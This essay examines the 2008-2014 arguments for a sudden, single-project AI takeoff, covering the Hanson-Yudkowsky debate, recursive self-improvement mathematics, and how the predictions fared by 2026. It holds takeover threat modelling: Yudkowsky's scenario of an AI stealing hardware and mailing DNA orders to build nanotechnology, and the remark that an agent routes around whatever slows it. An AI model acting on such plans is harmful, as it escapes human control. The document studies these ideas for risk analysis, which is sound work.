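# The classic arguments for a sudden, single-project AI takeoff, 2008 to 2014

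## What was claimed between 2008 and 2014, and by whom

An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to AI far beyond human ability. Between 2008 and 2014, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that this transition could take months, days or even less, and could happen inside a single project. A few colleagues developed the argument with them. Their most persistent opponent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University.

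The full claim is that a team will at some point build an AI good enough at AI research to improve itself. Each improvement would make it better at improving itself, so its ability would climb from around the human level to far above it before the rest of the world could respond. Rival AIs could not use these improvements because their designs would be different. One system could then quickly do technical work that would take people decades, and what happened next would depend on its goals.

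*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog exchange in which much of the argument for a sudden takeoff took shape. In a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that we are likely to see "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. He thought an AI undergoing this increase would probably get as far as developing full molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule.

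### Speed, suddenness and locality

The claim of a sudden, single-project takeoff combines three things that can vary separately: how long the takeoff lasts, whether it begins with a jump, and whether one project keeps the gains.

A takeoff is hard if it lasts minutes to months, which is too little time for the rest of the world to respond. Bostrom's "fast takeoff" is narrower, lasting minutes to days. A takeoff is local if one project or system gains far more than all others, and global if the gains spread over a whole economy. "FOOM" was the debaters' informal name for a takeoff that is both hard and local.

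Yudkowsky was less committed to a specific takeoff speed than the word FOOM suggests. Near the end of the exchange with Hanson, he measured time in the serial steps of a 2 GHz processor. A week is about 10^15 steps and a century about 10^19, which he called a narrow window. He thought his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years, or about 10^17 steps. This is a large concession, because two years is not a hard takeoff as defined above, and it gives governments time to notice and competitors time to copy. At that speed, the argument depends much more on locality.

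Hanson took the claim to be that an AI could go from unimportant to world-beating in about a week. He guessed that this meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, about one every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right. He pictured some number of years to push the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth to reach nanotechnology, and more after that.

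Suddenness is easy to confuse with speed, and the term "hard takeoff" often blurs the two. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called them "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath". Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* defines the first as a long run of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a jump to an extremely capable one. Its *Explosive aftermath* defines the second as extremely rapid improvement to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists.

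A sudden emergence and an explosive aftermath can each happen without the other. AI might improve steadily for twenty years, taking over one kind of work after another, until it does AI research better than people do and the last stretch takes a month. That would be an explosive aftermath without a sudden emergence. Or a laboratory might get a copy of a human brain running on a computer after decades of failed attempts, then need decades more to make it any cleverer. In that case the emergence would be sudden but the aftermath would be slow.

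In an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel said that the classic texts discuss the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence at length, but often treat the sudden arrival of human-level AI as mere background. He calls this sudden arrival the "brain in a box" scenario, after a phrase of Yudkowsky's. It matters because if capable systems instead spread gradually, people should see small failures before large ones, and the first system that can do everything a human can do will enter a world already full of powerful AI. Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson weakens this criticism a little, since he allowed for years of build-up. But if the build-up happens inside one laboratory, the result can still seem sudden to everyone outside it.

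Suddenness and locality are connected too. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of a human mind) notes that a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project to dominate the world, arguably requires a large discontinuity. A sudden, local takeoff may not require self-improvement, however. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay, argues for an extremely sharp and local takeoff without it, based on the guess that some future kind of AI will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. The essay describes this as wildly different from what has happened with large language models.

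### From Good to Bostrom

When Hanson seemed to credit Yudkowsky with the idea, Yudkowsky replied that he was hardly its inventor and pointed to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) opens with the passage Good wrote in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

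Good put no duration on the explosion in that passage, and he did not ask whether one machine or a whole industry would go through it. He also started from a machine already far above any human. Yudkowsky thought the process could start lower down, probably well before an AI could write its own textbook of AI theory. The speed, the locality and the lower starting point all had to come from later work:

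- 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the matter out on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. The exchange made locality a question in its own right. Hanson opened it with UberTool, an imaginary firm whose tools improve one another and which keeps them to itself until it can dominate most industries, and he asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.
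- 2010: The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in explicit premises, in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", and singled out the assumption that a gain in a designer's intelligence brings an equal gain in the intelligence of what it can design.
- 2010: Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, in "Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity", considered the case in which software is the last missing piece, so that plenty of cheap hardware stands ready when it arrives.
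- 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street, which turned a dispute scattered over dozens of posts into one continuous exchange.
- 2012: Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote a compact survey of the case, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which Yudkowsky recommended to newcomers.
- 2013: Yudkowsky's report recast Good's "unquestionably" as an open problem about quantities, namely how much further intelligence an AI gains when it spends its gains on becoming more intelligent.
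- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* added an equation for the speed of a takeoff and made decisive strategic advantage a central concept.

Bostrom's version of the argument, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, became the best known. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that the book spends more than a hundred pages on one fairly specific vision of the risk, and that reading it first drew him into the field.

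### AI as these authors saw it

No general AI system existed in 2008. There were specialized systems, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and competing plans for general ones, each with its own architecture. Yudkowsky had seen such designs at AGI conferences and found it very hard to imagine any two of them trading what they had learned. In his debate with Hanson, he gave the example of two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on that concept, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. He argued that this would happen even if both AIs ran the same source code, and that different architectures would make sharing far harder.

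He cited ordinary practice as evidence. Someone writing a chess program could get a database of stored games but not another program's digested understanding of chess. It was easier to relearn from raw examples, and only a few algorithms got any general uptake. He also had small teams in mind, because a well-designed mind would need so little data that "a small pool of programmer-teachers" could start it off, with a huge supply of electronic data later. He thought intelligence came mostly from architecture, and architecture mostly from deep insight. When a layman asked whether he was using neural networks, he said "emphatically not".

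Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long-running project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, was the most ambitious attempt to collect knowledge in one place. Hanson admired its size and integration. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear it even if it ran on a computer the size of the moon. Hanson granted that visionaries take incompatible approaches but denied that this was strong evidence about the mature technology, since new techniques usually start in a wide variety of styles and then converge on a few standards.

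It is a fair description of the field in 2008, and Yudkowsky openly relied on it. He concluded that an AI would do its own cognitive work rather than import it, provided that conditions did not change drastically. Bostrom's book, published six years later, still contained little about machine learning. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel recalled that the book's chapter on giving AI systems goals has about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward.

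### Hanson's rival forecast

Hanson was not a gradualist by ordinary standards. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. But he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

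Hanson expected emulations to come first, meaning scans of human brains detailed enough for a computer to run them as working minds. Trend projections suggested this would take two to six decades. He wrote that once a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups will try, and most will fail within a decade. Eventually, he thought, one of them would produce a clearly sane and cooperative emulation, which would then attract heavy investment. He could not imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

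Competitors then race to cut the cost of emulations. After several orders of magnitude of easy savings, further reductions are harder and come mostly from many small improvements. Someone starts selling emulations once they cost well below the wages of some profession, and buyers take months or years to get used to them.

After that, the whole economy speeds up. Hanson saw history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last, with farming and industry as the latest two. He expected the next transition to take a few years at most. The economy now takes well over a decade to double, and after the transition it would double every week to month. (An older estimate of his, which Yudkowsky cites, was a month to a year.) So Hanson's takeoff is fast and global. The leading firm makes many trillions, and a leading nation might dominate as much as Britain once did, but nobody takes over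 the world.

Shulman objected that emulation does not guarantee that outcome, because the first project to succeed could scan a few loyal experts and copy them into a workforce of millions with the same aims. Even with Hanson's technology, the takeoff would then be local, meaning concentrated in a single project.

Yudkowsky listed three outcomes that his account rules out. The first is a crude self-improving AI that climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. The second is an AI that lacks insight into its own workings, which programmers push somewhat beyond the human level while seeing only further smooth improvement. The third is a large population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills while the economy around them accelerates as a whole. This third outcome was his summary of Hanson's view of AI, and he warned that he might have summarised it wrongly.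 He thought smooth progress up to average human ability was less likely but possible, and said that it would count against him to some degree.

### The scenario of 2013

Yudkowsky's report contains a short story of how a hard takeoff might go. It has six steps:

1. An AI becomes the first to earn sustained returns from improving itself.
2. It rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to orders of magnitude more hardware on clustered servers.
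3. It puts these gains straight into further gains, on short timescales, because none of this requires anyone to build a new chip factory.
4. By the time the quick improvements run out, it is clever enough to solve a problem such as predicting how proteins fold.
5. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver in seventy-two hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, improved versions of the ribosomes that make proteins in living cells.
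6. Shortly afterwards it has its own nanotechnology and begins to build much faster processors.

He offered it as an illustration, alongside two milder outcomes in which self-improvement peters out or merely adds to the growth of the world economy. He cautioned that any concrete story brings in many extra assumptions, and these differ between steps. The first three steps involve software and spare computers. The fourth assumes that skill at self-improvement carries over into biology, and the last two assume that a few mailed parcels can substitute for an industrial base.

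Hanson had objected to that ending in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky discussed an earlier version. He remarked that taking over the world might need more than a few proteins ordered by mail. Yudkowsky asked why it should, since ribosomes are already fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves. Hanson replied that this assumed an extreme degree of intelligence. He said that a "week-old box" whose only visible effect on the world was a mail order for some proteins would need enough knowledge to build a small manufacturing industry more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

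## Recursive self-improvement as a closed loop

The 2013 scenario depends on its third step, in which the AI uses each gain to make further gains. Yudkowsky had argued for that step in a series of posts in late 2008. He thought that whatever had driven progress so far had not been improved by its own products. Evolution improved brains and brains improved technology, but brains did not improve evolution, nor did technology redesign brains. An AI that could work on its own design would break this pattern, so he concluded that past rates of progress were a poor guide to what would follow.

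### A program that can edit its own foundations

In his exchange of posts with Hanson, Yudkowsky sorted the causes behind any solved problem into five levels. If the solution is a bridge, the object level is the bridge itself. The knowledge level is what its designer knows, such as how gravity works. The metaknowledge level is the discoveries about how to discover things, such as science, that people used to gain that knowledge. The cognitive level is the brain circuitry that let them do science. The metacognitive level is natural selection, which built that circuitry.

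Some loops already exist at the lower levels. Knowledge leads to more knowledge, and farming feeds people who can spend their lives inventing. But the brain's circuitry has stayed roughly constant for the last ten thousand years. In Yudkowsky's summary, constant natural selection improved brains at a linear or mildly accelerating pace, and constant brains improved technology at an exponential pace or a little faster.

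Suppose someone asks a capable AI to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This resembles an ordinary programming task, like writing a chess program, except that the AI stores its own memories with X and can install the new algorithm in itself. Its object-level work then changes the memory system that all its other work depends on.

Many people told Yudkowsky that humanity was already improving itself recursively. He replied that "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry". Hanson answered that growth had opened up new channels for growth before, so the question was how similar those cases were to self-improving AI. He also thought people should test a new abstraction on nearby, well-understood cases before applying it to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans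 existed. Hanson granted that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to foresee it. This concession doesn't help Yudkowsky much, since an observer with no tested ideas also has little reason to trust any particular forecast.

### Folding

Yudkowsky called it "folding" when a process's output becomes its input. His example was a bond. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the total received is $10, then $20, then $30. In symbols, y = mt, where y is the total, t is time and m is the yearly payment. If the owner puts every payment into more bonds, the rate of gain depends on the total so far, with m now standing for the interest rate:

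dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt).

The straight line has become an exponential curve. In general, folding replaces y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y), so the speed of progress depends on the progress made so far.

One round of reinvestment isn't enough to make a strong loop. In his post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond paying $500 a year. The friend now earns $100,500 a year, so his total earnings still grow in a straight line. To test for a strong loop, Yudkowsky suggests giving the friend an unexpected $10,000. This raises his future earning rate if he habitually invests half of any money he finds, but has no lasting effect on it if he buys a fixed $100 of bonds a year whatever happens.

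Yudkowsky then applied this test to Moore's law, which he took to mean that computing power doubles every eighteen months. He imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 receiving sealed computers from 2018, and guessed that a doubling would then take perhaps seventeen months, whereas with computers from 1998 it might take nineteen. He concluded that engineers who merely use computers are in a weak loop. A commenter objected that nobody could design modern chips without modern machines to simulate them. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would make do with clusters of old machines, though he invited correction from anyone who worked there.

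Things change if the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months and the third 4.5:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + ... = 36 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into three years. Yudkowsky wrote the same idea as dy/dt = e^y, where y is the research time the engineers experience, and y also reaches infinity at a finite date. If speed rises smoothly instead of in jumps, that date comes sooner, after about 26 months. This version passes the windfall test easily, because chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast, as seen from outside.

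*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 described a similar loop in which the first doubling took two years and infinity was reached after four. Yudkowsky did not think the example was realistic. Known physics does not allow infinite computation in finite time. The engineers in his example also only get faster, whereas he thought smarter minds were the interesting part of the problem. Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out things that even the simplest growth models include.

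### Does a folded process have to fizzle or explode?

Self-improvement can also stall early. A compiler that optimises its own code might become 50% faster and then never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify some of its own rules of thumb, made a few further modifications and then stopped making progress.

Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons on average, but if that figure is 1.0006, the reaction grows and its output can double in a tenth of a second. Physicists call this multiplication factor k, and Yudkowsky used the same symbol for how much further improvement each improvement sets off. He argued that a self-improving AI should likewise "either flatline or blow up", because a smooth takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns to pass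 through an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

A simple family of equations puts this claim to the test. Let y be the AI's ability, starting at 1, and let

dy/dt = y^p.

The number p stands for the returns. When ability doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^p. Time is in years, so the AI starts out improving at 100% a year.

| p | Speed of improvement when ability doubles | Ability after ten years |
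|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as fast | 36 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times as fast | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2 times as fast | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 times as fast | reaches infinity at year ten |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as fast | reaches infinity at year two |

Every value of p between 0 and 1 gives growth that continues indefinitely without exploding, so a smooth takeoff doesn't need one exact law of diminishing returns. With p = 0.5, the AI is still improving after ten years, but at about 17% a year.

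Steady exponential growth does require p to be exactly 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which discusses the same family, notes that economists call this a "knife-edge" case. So Yudkowsky's keyhole is a fair objection to one kind of smooth takeoff, but not to smooth takeoffs in general. In that kind, which is close to what Hanson expected, the economy keeps growing exponentially but with a shorter doubling time.

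The reactor comparison probably made the keyhole look narrower than it is. In a reactor with a fixed k, there is almost no middle ground between dying away and growing exponentially, but an AI's k could change as the AI improves. With p = 0.5, the gains in the first three years are 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25. The second gain is 1.4 times the first and the third is 1.29 times the second, and this ratio keeps falling towards 1 without reaching it, even if nobody tunes the process.

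Yudkowsky has a good reply, though: history seems to rule out the low values of p. In his scheme, the shape of a folded process depends on the shape of the unfolded one. A value of 0.5 means that, with a constant outside researcher doing the work, twice the progress would take four times as long. He saw no such slowdown in the record. He thought brain evolution was roughly linear, which gives exponential growth when folded, and that technology was exponential, which reaches infinity in finite time when folded. A smooth takeoff would require returns to turn down at about the time AI took over the work. He listed this among the "small conceivable loopholes", since intelligent designers might face diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. But he found it contrived, and wondered why the easy gains should run out near the human level and not far above it.

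He can also argue that the table's use of years as the unit of time is arbitrary. If the AI starts out improving by 100% a day, then even with p = 0.5 it reaches 36 after ten days and about 34,000 after a year. The curve is smooth, but to people watching it would be a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, because he said the process would flatline or explode "from our perspective".

The point about timescale holds up better than the one about history, but it changes the argument, because speed now depends on how quickly the AI can go round the loop, and folding alone doesn't determine that. The point about history overlooks that technology did not grow exponentially under constant effort, since the number of people and the resources behind it were growing too. Yudkowsky partly noticed this in a postscript, where he wrote that he had been too quick to call the growth of knowledge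 exponential, and that resources were the clearer case because people reinvest them. If effort was growing, progress could be exponential even with p well below 1. Settling the matter requires measuring how much progress a given effort produces, and in 2013 Yudkowsky himself proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curves.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

These equations assume that every improvement feeds back at once. In practice an AI has to design, build and test each improvement first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "generation time" for the time one cycle of the loop takes. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, ability can't reach infinity by any finite date, however large the gains, because only a finite number of cycles can happen before then. If the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, as in the Moore's law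 example, ability can reach infinity by a finite date even with a fixed gain per cycle.

Real generation times vary enormously. It might take decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines, months to improve how a company trains its models, and seconds to improve the software wrapped around a model. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI better, so they would probably run out of gains quickly if nothing else changed. The paper considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over from people, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

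The same paper points out that the value of p depends on the scale of measurement. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same AI could have p = 0 on one scale and p = 1 on the other. Whether growth goes to infinity doesn't depend on the scale, but nobody can tell whether it will from returns over a limited stretch, because the returns may change later.

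### Engelbart's tools

Hanson had raised his own doubt earlier, using an imaginary firm called UberTool. He pointed out that tools help to improve other tools all the time, and that sometimes a group of them improves very quickly. But these bursts usually run out. By his count, no more than three in human history had lasted long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come closest to the UberTool plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, including at building better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that the team would have achieved much more if it had been given a glimpse of modern software.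 He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone who found UberTool implausible should find a self-improving AI more plausible.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Engelbart could make typing and editing easier, but the hard part of writing happens in the brain, where his tools had no effect. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, an expected 20% improvement would really be 2%, and even less of it would go into inventing better tools.

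His team also got most of its technology from outside. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work becomes a 0.5% improvement overall. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile in which only 1% of the uranium could take part in the chain reaction. He wrote that the outcome would be different if UberTool "was itself a mind" and could automate more and more of the thinking that outsiders had done.

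This account of why Engelbart failed is convincing, and it sets a demanding test for AI. In a later post, Yudkowsky noted that Engelbart would still have needed Intel for chips and a utility company for power, and that a group can't improve what it leaves to others. A modern AI company is in much the same position. A model that improves its own training methods may have a strong feedback loop in software while the supply of chips grows at its old pace. How far such a model could get depends on how much can be gained from software alone.

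### The paths Yudkowsky allowed and the ones he ruled out

Yudkowsky ruled out the three outcomes in a post of 3 December 2008, which also lists the paths he considered possible. Stating both makes his argument easier to check than most forecasts of its kind.

| Path | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Events up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A mind duller but much faster than its makers improves itself to the level of a very smart human, works out how intelligence works, and explodes | Allowed, as the main danger | Has not happened |
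| Programmers push a mind that can't redesign itself smoothly up to average human ability | Allowed, but it would count against him | The closest match |
| Programmers who really understand intelligence build a mind that modifies itself only in carefully verified steps | Allowed, as the only safe route he could see | Nobody has done it |
| A crude AI improves itself to the level of a very smart human and then stops | Ruled out | Has not happened |
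| Programmers push an AI beyond human ability, and it keeps improving smoothly without insight into its own workings | Ruled out | Open to dispute |
| Many specialised AIs trade skills, and the whole economy speeds up with them | Ruled out | Has not happened in that form |

The match in the second row is quite close. Companies trained successive language models using large amounts of text and computing power, and people did most of the work of improving them. Yudkowsky had supposed that such a mind might already be using so much hardware that adding more would not set off an explosion. Still, average human ability is a vague standard for systems that are far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. Yudkowsky also didn't say how likely he thought this path was, so it's hard to say how far off he was.

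Yudkowsky later defended his record on this point in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. According to *3rd discussion*, a partial record that Ngo wrote and Yudkowsky had not checked, Ngo said that deep learning had made recursive self-improvement less applicable than Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky accepted that deep learning had produced powerful abilities without it, but said he had never claimed that self-improvement was how AI would reach human-level generality. That is literally true of the 2008 list, which allows programmers to get an AI to that level themselves. But he had called that path less likely, and the main danger he described was an AI that got much of the way there on its own.

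The fifth row is harder to judge. A critic can point out that the leading systems now outperform most specialists at some kinds of mathematics and programming, and got there without an explosion. A defender can answer that no system yet matches a very smart human at everything, so the path Yudkowsky ruled out is still incomplete. Much also depends on what counts as insight into one's own workings. Today's models have extensive general knowledge of AI research, but neither they nor their makers can interpret most of what their networks compute. If general knowledge counts as insight, this path no longer describes the models. If insight requires understanding their own networks in detail, they lack it and have kept improving anyway.

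Yudkowsky did better on the last row. He argued that a human skill such as biology research is the end product of many processes inside one mind. He compared an AI with that skill and no others to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. The leading AI systems have turned out to be general, and the same model can write software, translate and answer questions about medicine. But several companies build such models, so their generality doesn't show that one project would pull far ahead.

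Steady progress so far is also weak evidence about folding. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reports that the length of computer tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, in recent years. But people did most of the work behind that growth, with rising budgets. Yudkowsky expected the curve to change only once AI was doing the work.

### When AI can do AI theory

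He expected the "real FOOM" to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. It would have to be able to rewrite not only its own code but also *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. He guessed that this ability would appear at about the time an AI could handle whatever humans can handle, though he called that guess untrustworthy. A cascade of smaller self-improvements might carry the AI to this point.

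By late 2026 AI had begun to do this work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes systems that revise their own answers, adapt the software around them, train on data they generate and, in a growing line of work, conduct AI research. People still direct most of that research.

Whether this counts against Yudkowsky depends on how literally one takes the textbook. A current model could probably produce a competent new edition from the published literature. If that is the threshold, AI has crossed it and no explosion followed within weeks. But he was writing about an AI that could take over its own development, which requires finding new ideas and judging which are worth pursuing. No AI has clearly shown that it can do this as well as the best researchers, let alone without them, so on that reading his prediction is still untested.

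In 2008 he contrasted slow human invention with an AI "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM". Another difficulty, which he did not foresee, is that most of a language model's ability lies in billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to improve them much by editing them directly. A better idea about AI often produces a better model only after a long training run. Even an AI that was excellent at AI theory might therefore spend much of its time waiting for training runs to finish, unless it also found ways to make them much shorter.

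## Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Even if an AI can complete rounds of self-improvement quickly, it won't get far if each round yields almost nothing. Yudkowsky called this yield the returns on cognitive reinvestment. In 2008 he mostly argued that the returns would be large, but his 2013 report treated their size as an open problem. Economists have since framed that problem in terms that people can try to measure.

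### Fermi's pile

In the report, Yudkowsky explains his factor k using the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started on 2 December 1942 in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. The reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Adding bricks gave each neutron more chances to hit uranium before it escaped, which raised k, the average number of further neutrons each neutron led to.

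Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. His team therefore put in rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and drew one out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. Before the last step Fermi announced that this time it would not level off. The count then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later.

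Fermi's pile had a neutron multiplication factor, k, of 1.0006, so the number of neutrons took about 1,155 generations to double. This took two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from the later breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached a k of 1.0006 by themselves, the same 1,155 generations would have taken a tenth of a second, and Fermi's twenty-eight minutes of growth would have taken 1.4 seconds.

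A hard takeoff therefore needs more than k above 1. Yudkowsky called the AI in his scenario "prompt critical", meaning that its k is above 1 even counting only improvements it can use quickly, such as new software or rented computers. He did not offer the pile as an argument, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. Unlike a pile, which won't push the cadmium rod back out, a capable agent will look for a way around whatever slows it down. Fermi also understood uranium well enough to calculate k in advance, but nobody could do that for minds.

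### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky described three outcomes for three sizes of k. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Many problems have exponentially many possible solutions, so each further step of improvement costs several times as much computing as the one before. Suppose that an amount of work w yields a return of log(w), and that the AI adds this return to its work and tries again:

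log(w), log(w + log(w)), log(w + log(w + log(w))), ...

With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. Reinvestment raises the work from 1,000 to about 1,007, too little to matter. In the accompanying story, engineers can build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of such AIs achieve little more than one, and human workers remain cheaper.

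The arithmetic rests on an unstated assumption that one extra unit of performance lets the AI do one extra unit of work. If each extra unit of performance instead let the AI do 2.7 times as much work, its capacity for work would grow in proportion to w, and the series would grow without limit. Logarithmic returns therefore don't guarantee a fizzle. The outcome also depends on how much more work a slightly better AI can do.

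In the "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, where clever people have reinvested their discoveries for centuries and growth has stayed roughly exponential. AI takes over a small part of the economy's thinking, then a larger part, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. The "intelligence explosion" is Yudkowsky's own scenario, with k well above 1 and short delays. He wrote that it supposes four things:

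- An AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than the people who invented it.
- It can make large gains with computing power that it already has or can quickly obtain, without a long unavoidable delay such as building a chip factory.
- It can keep reinvesting these gains until it is far better than humans at solving problems.
- It can turn this advantage into great power over the physical world, starting from the technology that people have at the time.

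The preference for quick gains follows from compound interest. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the investor keeps reinvesting, the hourly one grows about 6,300-fold in a year. An AI should therefore use up its software improvements before turning to factories.

It is harder to show that an AI can keep reinvesting for long enough. Yudkowsky argued that human minds leave a great deal of room for improvement. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He thought physics allowed thinking at least a million times as fast as ours, which would reduce a year of thought to thirty-one seconds or less. These points are good evidence that better minds are possible, but weaker evidence that an AI slightly better than its makers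 could find the improvements quickly.

Yudkowsky expected returns to depend on what the AI invested in. He ranked the quantity of minds lowest, their size and speed higher, and their quality highest. He argued that a hundred people working for one year can't usually replace ten people working for ten years, and that companies hire more researchers because they can't hire one with a brain three times as large. Hanson's forecast rested on copying human-equivalent minds, so Yudkowsky thought it left out the most productive investments and would be too low. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a formal model doesn't mean thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but still thought the omission biased the result, while admitting that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions.

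### Evidence that points both ways

Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had ever seen anything that should change their estimate of these returns. His list of candidates included the following.

| Investment | Return |
|---|---|
| Exponentially more computing power for the same chess program | Only linear gains in search depth and rating |
| Better chess software | Deep Rybka 3 rated about 3,200, against about 2,700 for Deep Blue, with roughly a fifth of the computing power |
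| Exponentially more money and researcher time at Intel | Exponentially better chips, with the chips improving faster than the spending grew |
| Scientific papers, doubling about every 27 years | Perhaps no more change in the world from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970 |
| A growing world population | Exponential economic output, growing faster than the population |

Someone who expects a fizzle can cite the first or fourth row, and someone who expects an explosion can cite the second. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about science, suspecting that social factors diluted the average researcher's contribution about as fast as new researchers arrived. His list also included the evolution of the human brain, which he considered the best evidence for high returns.

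He drew no single law from these facts, because they concern different investments and are all true at once. A good theory would have to fit every one of them. He also rejected counting cases, which would treat each curve as a random draw from the same pool and AI's curve as the next draw. He wanted a causal model instead, for example one that predicted a chess program's strength from its computing power and the hours engineers had spent on it.

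A conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil shows why Yudkowsky cared about the causes of a trend. Kurzweil had a chart on which Moore's law continued at its usual pace past the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the trend that far. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought the trend depended on the engineers, so faster engineers should speed it up.

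He compared this with a point the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted once the central bank tried to exploit it, because people changed their expectations. Similarly, a growth curve measured while humans did the research may not hold once AI does it. Hanson distrusted this approach because nobody can observe "difficulty" or "knowledge" as directly as the number of transistors on a chip.

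### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already divided the case into steps. He used "AI" for a system of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
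3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
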